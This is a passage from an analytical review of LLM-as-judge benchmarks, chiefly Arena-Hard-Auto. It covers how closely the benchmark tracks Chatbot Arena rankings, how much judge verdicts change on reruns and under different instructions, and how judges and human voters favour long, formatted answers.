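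The GPT-4-Turbo judge's preference for OpenAI models looks small when measured in ranks. Compared with the arena's hard-prompt ranking, five OpenAI models placed an average of 0.6 positions higher, and four Claude models placed an average of one position lower. (The paper prints 0.8 for the Claude models, apparently because it divided the total by five instead of four.) No model moved by more than two places. But ranks are a coarse measure, because a model can gain several points without overtaking another.

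With the ensemble, the OpenAI models placed 0.4 positions too low on average and the Claude models half a position too high. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of less self-bias, but the evidence is weak, because the nine models were off by a total of eight places under the ensemble and seven under GPT-4-Turbo alone. The ensemble's errors were about as large but no longer favoured OpenAI. The ensemble's clearest advantage is its Spearman correlation, which is 3.3 points higher than GPT-4-Turbo's.

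Yin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Arena*, extended the idea of an ensemble by having every model judge the others, giving more weight to the judgments of higher-ranked models. Their rankings reached a Spearman correlation of 0.974 with Chatbot Arena over 66 models. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a single judge, reached 0.935 in the same test. The test did not include Arena-Hard-Auto.

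How the judge is asked to compare answers also matters. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied the prompts, the judge and the form of the verdict separately on 18 models. With the same judge and method, Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts gave higher correlations than AlpacaEval's, in line with BenchBuilder's aim. The five-level verdict usually did worse than asking which answer was better. With GPT-4-0314 as the baseline and Bradley–Terry scoring, the simpler question raised the Spearman correlation from 0.89 to 0.93 for GPT-4-Turbo and from 0.81 to 0.90 for Llama 3.1 70B. Gao and colleagues suspect that weaker models struggle with complex instructions. If so, the instructions may explain part of Llama 3 70B's poor result above, and a cheaper open judge might do well with simpler ones.

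### Why a wide field flatters a benchmark

The 20 models in the 2024 validation ranged from GPT-4-Turbo down to Llama 2 70B and Vicuna 33B, and their Arena-Hard-Auto scores ran from 82.6 to 8.6. With a spread this wide, most pairs of models are easy to rank, and a rank correlation counts those pairs fully.

Imagine a crude benchmark that can sort 20 models into four tiers of five but has no idea of the order inside a tier and shuffles each one at random. The squared rank differences would add up to 20 per tier on average, or 80 in all. This gives

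ρ = 1 − (6 × 80) / (20 × 399) = 0.94

The crude benchmark's correlation would be about as high as Arena-Hard-Auto's 0.932, and its average tau would be 0.79, against 0.80 for Arena-Hard-Auto. A benchmark can therefore correlate above 0.9 with the arena ranking while giving no information about the order of close models, which is what a developer with two similar checkpoints cares about. This doesn't show that Arena-Hard-Auto orders close models at random.

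Gao and colleagues measured the effect by recalculating Kendall's tau on progressively closer pairs of models. They left out pairs with overlapping confidence intervals on the arena, so that the benchmark was not penalized on models that voters could not separate either. The correlation fell sharply for almost every combination of judge and prompts. For example, with GPT-4o judging AlpacaEval's prompts, it fell by 25 points when only pairs within about 40 arena points were compared. On the usual Elo scale, a 40-point lead means that voters who pick a winner choose the stronger model about 56% of the time. Developers often compete over even smaller leads.

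### Re-tests on newer models

*Auto-Arena* (2024) provided early outside evidence, reporting a Spearman correlation of 85.7% for Arena-Hard on nine models. With so few models, one misplaced model can move the figure by several points, so it is weak evidence by itself.

In November 2025, Liu, Liu and Cohan published a larger test in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*. They compared several benchmarks on 23 models, from Gemini 2.0 Flash down to Gemma 2 2B and Tulu 2 70B. Their main reference was the arena's style-controlled ranking of April 2025, but they also gave correlations with a ranking without style control.

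| Spearman correlation with | Style-controlled arena ranking | Uncontrolled arena ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.905 | 0.936 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, style-controlled | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.761 | 0.839 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.815 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that all the benchmarks now correlate less well with the arena than they did at release, probably because the models are stronger. This is clearly true of length-controlled AlpacaEval, whose correlation with an uncontrolled ranking fell from 0.919 to 0.815. It is less clear for Arena-Hard-Auto, whose correlation with an uncontrolled ranking was originally 0.932 and is 0.936 in the new test. The lower figure of 0.905 was measured against a different reference, so it is not evidence of decline on its own.

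The scores follow the arena ranking less closely among the top models than the overall correlation suggests. Among the ten models that the arena ranked highest, the published scores give a Spearman correlation of only about 0.34, compared with 0.86 among the other thirteen. Gemini 1.5 Flash was ninth of the 23 on the arena and third on Arena-Hard-Auto, while Llama 3.1 405B was fifth on the arena and tenth on the benchmark. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but one would expect this pattern if the models' wide range of ability were raising the overall correlation. IFEval, which uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit instructions and does not judge their quality, reached a correlation of 0.919 with the arena on the same 23 models.

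The scores agreed much less with the arena in a test with fewer weak models. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ran version 2.0 on 22 models, including o3, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared the results with arena scores from September 2025. They used five open-weight judges and tried each of the 22 models as the baseline. Averaged over the baselines, Kendall's tau with the arena ranged from 0.34 for the smallest judge, Qwen3 8B, to 0.51 for GPT-OSS 120B. The comparable figure in 2024 was 0.80. The benchmark therefore reversed the arena's order for between a quarter and a third of model pairs, compared with a tenth for the original version.

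This test differed from the official configuration. It used neither Gemini 2.5 nor GPT-4.1 as a judge, presented each pair of answers in only one order, and used a single baseline for both technical and creative prompts. But the larger judges are much newer than GPT-4-Turbo and probably no weaker, so poor judging ability doesn't obviously explain such a large drop.

Using a baseline doesn't explain the drop either. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had the judges compare every pair of models directly, tau was still only 0.33 to 0.51. But a bad baseline can lower tau. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau was 0.58 when Qwen3 32B was the baseline and 0.32 when it was o3, the strongest model in the set. o3 beat all the others on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which every model loses to the baseline does little to rank them.

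Baselines of moderate strength worked best. The official baseline for hard prompts, o3-mini, was a good choice because it distinguished between models on a larger share of prompts than any other baseline. It will not stay a good choice as models improve, because once most new models beat it easily, their wins will be as uninformative as the losses to o3 were.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated how many prompts it takes to tell two close models apart. If one model does better on 55% of the prompts where their results against the baseline differ, detecting this with 80% probability takes 617 such prompts. Even with o3-mini as the baseline, only 61% of prompts qualify, so the benchmark would need about 1,000 in total, and version 2.0 has 750. With an average baseline, 54% qualify and the total rises to 1,143. A test that also uses the size of each win would lower that figure to about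 930, still more than version 2.0 has. Adding prompts would give a more precise measure of the judge's preferences but would not bring them closer to the voters'.

Version 2.0's technical prompts might account for some of the mismatch with the overall arena. Lushtaku and colleagues removed this difference in August 2026 by giving judges 100 English prompts from the arena itself, with answers from its 20 most-voted models. Arena-Hard's judging setup, with Gemini 3.1 Flash as the judge, reached a Spearman correlation of 0.75. This is roughly consistent with a tau of 0.5, since tau is usually lower than Spearman. Lushtaku and colleagues also attribute the lower correlation to the models being stronger and more closely matched. But their 95% interval runs from 0.41 to 0.93, so the setup may still work about as well as it did in 2024.

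The researchers also measured how well the judge predicted individual votes, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Arena-Hard's setup scored 0.16, and the researchers themselves scored only about 0.2 when they labelled 200 prompts by hand. Individual votes are very hard for anyone to predict, so a low kappa does not rule out a good ranking. When models are close, though, even a modest bias in the judge can reverse their order.

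A judge trained on arena votes can still predict votes on new models. In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which replaces the prompted judge with a reward model trained on millions of arena votes. To test it, Arena trained a version on data up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to models released afterwards. The rank correlation with live votes exceeded 0.98. In pairwise comparisons of more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the gap was more than 10 points, and every time when it was more than 15. Arena reports that the reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than prompted judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

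These are Arena's own results, and AutoEval has advantages that Arena-Hard-Auto lacks. AutoEval uses fresh prompts from live traffic and combines its own votes on the new model with human votes on the others. Arena says that a reward model has to keep up with changes in what users want and with smaller and smaller differences between models. Arena-Hard-Auto's judge isn't trained on votes, and its prompts stay the same until someone releases a new version.

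## How much the verdicts change when the judging is repeated

Two runs of Arena-Hard-Auto on the same answers can produce nearly the same score but different outcomes on a fifth of the prompts. Setting the judge's temperature to zero doesn't prevent this, even though the judge then always takes the most probable next token. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) lists the likely reasons, all of which lie with the company that hosts the model and are invisible to customers. Rounding errors depend on how many requests the hardware processes together, some models send a request through different internal parts depending on what else arrived with it, and not all the hardware is the same.

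LMSYS noticed in 2024 that verdicts can change when the judging is repeated, and had the judge assess the same GPT-3.5-Turbo answers three times. The scores were close, at 23.05, 22.93 and 22.75, but LMSYS published only these totals, which can stay steady even when many individual verdicts change.

### One setup, run three times

In October 2026, Yorke examined the individual verdicts on the 500 hard prompts of version 2.0. She used a fixed set of answers from GPT-4.1 mini, the tested model, and o3-mini, the baseline. A fixed version of GPT-4.1 judged them at temperature zero with the standard instructions. Yorke put the verdicts on her evenly spaced scale, here from −2 to +2, and averaged each prompt's scores over the two answer orders. A positive average counts as a win for the tested model, a negative one as a loss and zero as a tie.

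Three runs on the same day scored 52.82, 54.02 and 53.50, but an average of 21.2% of prompts changed outcome between one run and another. Most of these changes were moves into or out of a tie. Only 2.0% of prompts switched from a win to a loss or from a loss to a win.

The total score barely changes because the changes on individual prompts mostly cancel out. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in the tested model's favor and 49 in the baseline's. On Yorke's scale, a one-step change on one prompt moves the total by 0.05 points. If all 105 had moved one step in the same direction, the score would have shifted by 5.3 points, but a net difference of seven prompts shifts it by only 0.35. The actual difference was 1.2 points, so some moves must have been larger than others, or some verdicts changed in strength without changing the winner.

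The 1.2-point difference has a 95% interval of 0.05 to 2.39, so it would still have counted as statistically significant in a standard test, even though the two runs used the same setup. With three pairs of runs to compare, one such false alarm is not very surprising. Yorke also scored the three runs by the official method, alongside published judgments of 27 other models. GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th. Several of its neighbors are within about two points of one another, so a small shift was enough to move it four places.

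### Where the changes occur

To find out which prompts change outcome, Yorke used one run to measure how decisive the judge was and the other two to count changes. Of the prompts with an average verdict of exactly zero, 43.4% changed outcome. The rate was 33.8% for prompts half a level from zero, 17.6% for those a full level away, and about 5% beyond that. The pattern is mostly arithmetic, because changing the verdict by one level in one of the two orders moves the average by half a level, which is enough to break a tie. A prompt at 1.5 keeps its winner unless the verdicts shift by at least three levels in total.

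The scoring rule causes a few of the changes, because it counts a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other as a win. When Yorke counted those cases as ties, the rate fell only to 19.3%. She could not tell whether the remaining changes come from prompts on which the answers are equally good or from an inconsistent judge.

The choice of models also raises the rate. Yorke picked this pair because its published score was close to 50%, which means many near-ties, and she expects less change where one model is clearly better. Baselines of moderate strength, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues found most informative, probably also produce the most unstable verdicts, since more models are closely matched with them.

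One programming prompt came with three worked examples, so Yorke could check the verdict by running both models' programs on them. The baseline's program passed all three and GPT-4.1 mini's failed all three. The judge had nevertheless given GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win in a May run. When Yorke repeated that run in August, the judge favored the baseline.

### Changing the judge's instructions

Yorke also varied the instructions in three ways. She replaced the usual criteria with a set that puts accuracy first, asked for the verdict without any reasoning, and told the judge that the prompt was a coding task. She ran each of the eight possible combinations at least twice.

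Comparing two setups directly would mix the effect of the instructions with ordinary rerun noise. Yorke therefore subtracted the average of the two setups' rerun rates from the rate at which their verdicts differed. For example, the accuracy-first setup differed from the standard one on 26.9% of prompts. The two setups' rerun rates were 21.2% and 19.3%, so the excess was 6.7 points.

| Setup | Mean score | Outcomes changed on a rerun | Outcomes changed from standard | Excess over reruns |
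|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.45 | 21.2% | – | – |
| Coding description | 53.87 | 17.7% | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy first | 52.96 | 19.3% | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Accuracy first, coding description | 53.09 | 19.3% | 28.2% | 7.9 points |
| Verdict only | 49.36 | 5.6% | 41.6% | 28.2 points |
| Verdict only, coding description | 49.92 | 7.0% | 37.7% | 23.6 points |
| Accuracy first, verdict only | 49.48 | 2.0% | 46.6% | 35.0 points |
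| All three changes | 49.74 | 3.4% | 44.3% | 32.0 points |

Putting accuracy first hardly changed the score but changed the winner on a noticeable number of prompts. The coding description had a clear effect only on the mathematics prompts, which it described incorrectly. Only 26.4% of prompts had the same outcome in all 17 runs.

Asking for the verdict alone made the judge far more repeatable, partly because it called ties on 43.5% of prompts, up from 18.5%. This setup also dropped the instructions to write an answer first and look for errors, so the missing explanation may not be the only cause. A more repeatable judge is not necessarily a better one. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on other benchmarks at temperature zero. Qwen3 8B had a test–retest reliability above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, yet it chose the answer in the same position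 about 69% of the time.

Replacing the judge can also change the verdicts while barely changing the total score. In Yorke's May runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a total within 0.2 points of GPT-4.1's but a different outcome on 38.3% of prompts. Yorke ran Gemini only once and with different generation settings, so the change of model may not account for all of the disagreement.

### Why another test found lower rates

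Ayyagari found much lower rates. The test used version 0.1 and compared ten models of varying strength against GPT-4-0314. Four judges each repeated the whole benchmark ten times. The chance that two runs disagreed on a comparison was 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3.6% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. On AlpacaEval's prompts, the highest rate was 9.7%, for Sonnet 4.5.

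Ayyagari and Yorke used different judges, but almost everything else about their tests differed too. Most of Ayyagari's ten models were probably far from evenly matched with a baseline from 2023, so fewer comparisons were close. Each of Ayyagari's outcomes also came from a single call to the judge, with three possible verdicts, whereas each of Yorke's combined two calls. If each call had an independent 10% chance of changing, at least one of the two would change 19% of the time, though this wouldn't always change the outcome.

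Yorke suspects that the form of the output matters most, because her verdict-only setups fall within Ayyagari's range. But it can't be the only factor, since Ayyagari's judges also had to write an explanation before the verdict.

Ayyagari's figures are also a lower bound, because nothing in the test stopped the hosting service from returning stored responses to repeated requests. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that 99.8% of the repeats in one experiment were at first stored copies of earlier responses, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

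In both tests, verdicts often changed on close comparisons, but the changes mostly cancelled out in the total. With Gemini as judge, the verdict changed at least once in ten runs on 12.5% of comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The top three and top five models were still the same in every run. Sonnet 4.5 was a less consistent judge, and its top three differed in at least half of all pairs of runs.

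Ayyagari then asked how much of the uncertainty in a ranking comes from the judge and how much from the choice of prompts. When Gemini judged each prompt once, six of the nine adjacent pairs in the ranking of ten models were too close to separate with 95% confidence. A perfectly repeatable judge would also have left six pairs unseparated, because a different sample of 500 prompts could have reversed their order. For the other judges, rerun noise added at most one more pair that couldn't be separated. Repeating the judging makes a score more precise for these particular prompts, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having too few prompts.

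### Do the judge's reasons explain its verdicts?

A judge might give the same verdict every time and still not follow the criteria in its instructions. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, using Arena-Hard-Auto's original 500 prompts but their own judge instructions. The judge compared the two answers separately on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion should count for the task, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers used regression to measure how well the five criterion scores predicted the overall verdict.

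| Judge | Share of variation in the overall verdict left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that much of the judging is noise, but the regression gives each criterion the same weight on every prompt, whereas the judge was instructed to adapt the weights to the task. A judge that adapted them sensibly would also leave some variation unexplained. DeepSeek's figures have the further problem that about 13% to 17% of its scores in the settings behind them were unreadable, and the researchers recorded those as "no preference".

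The judge also ranked answers in nearly the same order on different criteria, such as style and correctness, with a rank correlation above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Part of this overlap may reflect real differences in quality, because the tested models ranged from GPT-4 down to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that would lose on almost any criterion. Still, if a judge rarely separates style from correctness, developers have little reason to trust its breakdown of why an answer won.

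These judges were small or old even in 2025, and none of them is an official judge for the benchmark. The best of the four left about a quarter of the variation unexplained, and a stronger judge might well leave less. The official instructions don't require separate scores on each criterion, so nobody can run the same check on ordinary Arena-Hard verdicts.

Feuer and colleagues also criticize the Bradley–Terry step, arguing that it forces the models into a consistent order and hides the uncertainty in the verdicts. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the criterion scores explained about 74% of the variation in the overall scores before this step and 99.8% after it.

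The ranking looks more stable than the individual verdicts, probably mainly because about a thousand verdicts per model are combined into one number and random errors largely cancel, as they did in Yorke's runs. The Bradley–Terry model probably matters less, since comparing every model with a single baseline never produces a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The 99.8% is weaker evidence than it looks because it apparently comes from a regression with five predictors and only about a dozen models, which would fit closely in almost any case.

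### Comparing checkpoints and labeling answers

A one-point difference between two similar checkpoints on a single run means very little to a developer. Ayyagari considers Arena-Hard gaps of less than 3 points unsupported, though the threshold depends on the number of prompts and the models involved. He recommends running the judge at least five times. At the $20 per model that Li and colleagues reported, five runs would cost about $100 per checkpoint. Because both checkpoints answer the same prompts, the developer should resample the prompts for both together and look at the difference in their scores. Checking whether two separate confidence intervals overlap ignores this pairing and results in too many ties. Yorke and Ayyagari held the models' answers fixed, and generating new ones would add more variation.

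Anand estimates a much higher threshold. With one judge and 500 prompts, the smallest difference that a pairwise benchmark can detect is about 10 points, and 37 of 53 improvements in published papers were smaller than that. The estimate is rough, since it rests on only 11 models and about 20 prompts. It is also for improvements that would hold up with a different judge, which are harder to establish. By Anand's formula, about 9 of the 10 points would remain even with unlimited prompts, because judges differ in which models they favor. A developer who only wants to know which checkpoint one judge prefers can work with smaller gaps, but a claim that one model is better in general needs a second judge.

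Using single verdicts as preference labels for training is riskier, because errors in individual labels don't cancel before training. In Yorke's runs, repeating the judging rarely reversed the winner, so for a developer who discards ties, it would mainly change which pairs enter the training set. Many of those pairs would be near-ties, and Yorke suggests, but hasn't tested, that labels on two equally correct answers may teach a model presentation instead of quality. Keeping only pairs with a clear margin in both orders would remove most of the unstable labels.

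Another option is to judge each pair several times and take the majority verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 closely matched pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority, and it took 11 votes to reproduce the 50-vote majority with 95% probability. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between votes, so some of the disagreement came from position bias. Voting reduces random error but would not remove a preference for longer answers.

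## Where the preference for long and formatted answers comes from

An Arena-Hard-Auto score can favor long and heavily formatted answers because the human voters whose choices the benchmark imitates prefer them, because the judge prefers them, or because of the rule that turns verdicts into a score. The source matters to a developer because longer answers with more bullet points will help a model on the arena only if the voters like them too.

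### What arena voters reward

The arena's own estimates of how length and formatting affect votes come from LMSYS's 2024 post *Does style matter?*, which introduced style control. LMSYS added four features to the Bradley–Terry regression: the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of lists, headers and bold passages. It divided each difference by the total for the two answers, so 20 extra tokens count for much more between two very short answers than between two long ones. It then put the features on a common scale so that their coefficients could be compared.

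| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The coefficients are in the same units as model strength. If two models are equally strong but one writes answers one unit longer on this scale, the formula gives that model 1 / (1 + exp(−0.249)), or 56%, of the votes. If its answers are instead the same length but have one extra unit each of lists, headers and bold text, it gets only 52%.

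Length mattered far more to these voters than formatting did. Long answers usually contain more formatting, so a regression that leaves out length attributes some of length's effect to formatting. Without length, the three formatting coefficients add up to 0.211, nearly three times their total when length is included. Leaving out formatting raises the length coefficient only from 0.249 to 0.267.

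The regression can't show whether voters liked the length itself. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that works through the steps is longer and also more likely to be right. People who choose it may be rewarding the reasoning, but their votes would still increase the estimated effect of length.

Votes collected by another company, Scale AI, show a similar pattern. *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally shows users two anonymous answers and asks which they prefer. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also favored richer formatting. Most prompts were everyday conversation, only 12.4% involved coding, and 89% of the users had a college degree, so the preference is not limited to technical questions or poorly educated readers.

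The same users preferred answers that took longer to load, though they probably didn't enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a delay with more careful thought, or that slow answers have some other advantage the regression doesn't include. The estimated effect of length could also include unmeasured advantages.

### How the preference could reach a judge

Models may learn part of this preference from human choices. *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (2024) reports that the answers people chose in preference data were generally longer than the ones they rejected, and that ten widely used reward models gave higher scores as answers got longer. It also cautions that length alone may not explain these choices, since people may have chosen the longer answers for their detail.

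Even a small imbalance in the training data can produce a strong preference. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) first trained a reward model on pairs without any lists. When it compared two versions of an answer that differed only in list formatting, it chose the version with the list 51% of the time, which is close to chance. They then added just 0.7% more pairs, in which the answer with a list always won, and the figure rose to 77.5%. The same amount of data favoring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Real preference data is less one-sided than the added pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how strong a preference a reward model learns from ordinary votes.

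Preference training probably explains only part of this preference. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models and found that those of similar size had similar preferences, even when their developers had trained them differently. Tuning a pretrained model also changed its preferences little. A judge may therefore have learned much of what it prefers from the ordinary text used in pretraining, where longer treatments of a subject are often more thorough.

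### Separate scores for style and correctness

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that style sways Arena-Hard-Auto's verdicts. The researchers changed the judge's instructions so that it gave a preference on each of five criteria (completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness) as well as an overall verdict. They calculated how closely models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores, and averaged the results over four judges (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

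| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges give style and completeness much more weight than the other criteria. They argue this explains why one tuned Llama 3 model with only 8 billion parameters, which gave long, didactic and blandly polite answers to every prompt, scored above GPT-4.

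The correlation of 0.999 doesn't establish this. The judge gave the style score and the overall verdict in the same response, so it may have chosen the better answer on other grounds and then scored style to match. *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, by the same first author, later found that judges rank answers almost identically on most criteria. As in that study, the tested models differed so widely in quality that scores on most criteria would follow the overall score. The low correlation for safety may only mean that most models were about equally safe, since their safety scores were nearly identical.

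Conciseness is the exception, so the judges evidently didn't give the same mark for everything. Models that they considered concise gained little from it overall. This fits a preference for long answers, but the better models in this group may also have happened to write more. Counting tokens and headers, as LMSYS did, would be a firmer test because it measures style without the judge.

The researchers also damaged answers deliberately, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. They altered all of the best-scoring model's answers in one way and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. To add factual errors, they changed one important fact in each answer themselves, for example by replacing "always" with "never". GPT-4o-mini made the other changes, with instructions to keep every factual claim.

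| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

These are shares of the original score, so a model at 50 would fall to 43.5 with the factual errors, 18.5 with compression and 2 with sarcasm.

The comparison is uneven because a single wrong fact leaves the rest of a long answer intact, while sarcasm affects every sentence. Arena voters might also punish a deliberately irritating assistant severely. The loss for errors may also be small because GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, didn't notice them. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* distinguishes such judgment errors from biases towards something irrelevant to the task.

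The judge also did not penalize every flaw of style heavily, since bland repetition lowered the score less than a wrong fact did. The result for compression is the most relevant to length bias. The shorter answers were supposed to contain the same facts but still lost almost two-thirds of the score. Some of that loss may be deserved, because compression can remove explanations and worked steps without removing a factual claim.

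Feuer and colleagues also compared eight leading models' scores on Arena-Hard-Auto and the human arena with their results on LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. Arena-Hard-Auto's scores had correlations of 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, while the human arena's had correlations of 0.65 and 0.68. One would expect this difference if the judge gave more weight to presentation than human voters do. The evidence is weak, though, because the comparison covers only eight models and the benchmark's prompts differ from the arena's.

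### Does the scoring rule enlarge the effect?

Arena-Hard-Auto counts a strong preference as three wins, which could increase or reduce the effect of style. Suppose a model wins 50 comparisons slightly and loses 50 slightly, for a score of 50%. If better formatting turns ten of the slight wins into strong ones, the model has 70 weighted wins out of 120, or 58.3%. Its unweighted score would still be 50%.

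Style might matter only when the judge is otherwise undecided. Suppose a model has 20 strong wins, 20 strong losses and 60 close comparisons split evenly between slight wins and slight losses. If better formatting turns ten of the slight losses into slight wins, the model's plain win rate rises from 50% to 60%. Its weighted score rises only to 55.6%, because strong verdicts count three times as much as slight ones and dilute the change.

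Researchers do not appear to have measured which of these happens in practice. Most studies of style bias record only which answer the judge preferred, not how strongly. Researchers could test this by scoring existing Arena-Hard judgments with and without the threefold weighting and comparing the style coefficients.

### Inherited or amplified

To find out whether a judge inherits the voters' preference or amplifies it, a researcher would fit the same regression to human votes and to the judge's verdicts on the same pairs:

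P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βA − βB + γd)))

Here d is the difference in style between the two answers, such as in length, and γ is the weight that the voters or the judge give it. If the judge's γ matches the voters', the benchmark inherits their bias, and if it is larger, the benchmark amplifies that bias.

A larger γ may only mean that the judge is more consistent than the voters, because random disagreement shrinks every coefficient in the regression. Suppose the regression on human votes estimates a strength gap of 0.4 between two models and a style weight γ of 0.25, while the regression on the judge's verdicts estimates 0.8 and 0.5. Both numbers have doubled, so the judge ranks the models as the voters do. The ranking could change only if γ grows by a larger factor than the gaps between models.

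Human and GPT-4 preferences must be compared on the same pairs of answers, as *From Lists to Emojis* shows. Zhang and colleagues compared about 50,000 human votes from the arena with 170,000 GPT-4 verdicts on different pairs from AlpacaEval. The winning answers were 20% longer than the losing ones in the arena and 36% longer in AlpacaEval. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers in the arena, compared with 42.8% and 16.8% in AlpacaEval. They conclude that GPT-4 usually has the same preferences as people, but more strongly.

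However, the two sets contain different answers. Every AlpacaEval comparison includes an answer from a strong GPT-4 baseline, and many of the 258 tested models were much weaker. If the baseline wrote longer answers with more bold text and also deserved to win, a fair judge would produce the same pattern. GPT-4 showed less preference for length in UltraFeedback, where it scored helpfulness, truthfulness and other qualities separately. The winners there were 13% longer, a smaller gap than in the human votes.

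Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled test. They took 200 answers with a particular feature, removed only that feature, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare the two versions. It chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the one with a list 75.75% of the time, counting ties as half. The judge clearly responds to formatting itself, but without human choices on these pairs, we can't tell whether it does so more than people do.

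### Why AlpacaEval changed course

AlpacaEval's designers paid crowd workers to compare pairs of answers to about 650 instructions, with four people judging each pair, and ran many automatic judges on the same pairs. Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, a copy of the project's documentation, reports how often the humans and each automatic judge chose the longer answer, excluding pairs of nearly equal length.

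| Who judged | Chose the longer answer |
|---|---|
| People | 64% |
| GPT-4 with AlpacaFarm's instructions | 60% |
| GPT-4 with AlpacaEval's instructions | 68% |
| GPT-4 with LMSYS's instructions | 74% |
| Claude | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79% |

The designers' own judge chose the longer answer only four points more often than people did, so not correcting for length seemed reasonable. A rule of always picking the longer answer matched the human majority 62.2% of the time, almost as often as an individual person matched the majority of the others (65.7%). The documentation therefore suggests that the bias may lie with the human annotators, and advises against judges that choose the longer answer more than about 70% of the time.

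Dubois and colleagues point out that length can predict human preference at first but become less predictive as developers optimize for the leaderboard score. Long answers in an ordinary sample often contain more information, so an automatic judge and human voters can choose them equally often for different reasons. If developers then add padding, people may reject it while the judge continues to reward it. AlpacaEval was vulnerable to this, since asking a model for more detail could raise its win rate considerably.

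The table also shows that GPT-4's preference for longer answers depends on its instructions. With one set of instructions, it chose the longer answer less often than people did, and with another, ten points more often. A bias measured with one benchmark's instructions may therefore not apply to another's.

### Closer comparisons with human judgments

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* comes closest to the regression test described above. Li, Zhou and colleagues took about 5,200 conversations with human votes from Chatbot Arena, collected the verdicts of 32 models on the same answers, and fitted the same kind of regression to each. The regression included 29 properties, among them length, formatting, clarity and errors of different severity. The researchers measured length by counting words and had GPT-4-Turbo rate the other properties.

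Length was more prominent among people's preferences than among those of GPT-4-Turbo, tested in the same version that judges Arena-Hard-Auto 0.1. It was among people's three most preferred properties for requests for advice, casual conversation and knowledge questions, but was not in GPT-4-Turbo's top three for any of nine groups of prompts. GPT-4-Turbo favored correctness more strongly than people did. An otherwise equal answer with fewer severe errors had a 76% chance of winning with GPT-4-Turbo and a 63% chance with people.

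This is evidence against amplified length bias in the original judge, but it has several weaknesses. GPT-4-Turbo both identified the errors and judged the answers, so it would penalize the errors it found more than people who missed them would. It also favored answers that "contain rich info", and some of its preference for length may have been counted under that separate property. Finally, its instructions here were far simpler than Arena-Hard-Auto's, consisting of a single question about which response was better.

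Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and asked people and models to judge the same rewrites. Because rewriting can introduce other changes, they also rewrote each exaggerated answer back to its plain form and compared the two rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The models were four reward models and three prompted judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

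The preference for lists is a good example of inherited bias. On the rewritten pairs, the reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time. People chose it about as often, so the models do not seem to have amplified the human preference. In a sample of the models' training data, annotators had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one. This rate was probably lower because those answers also differed in content.

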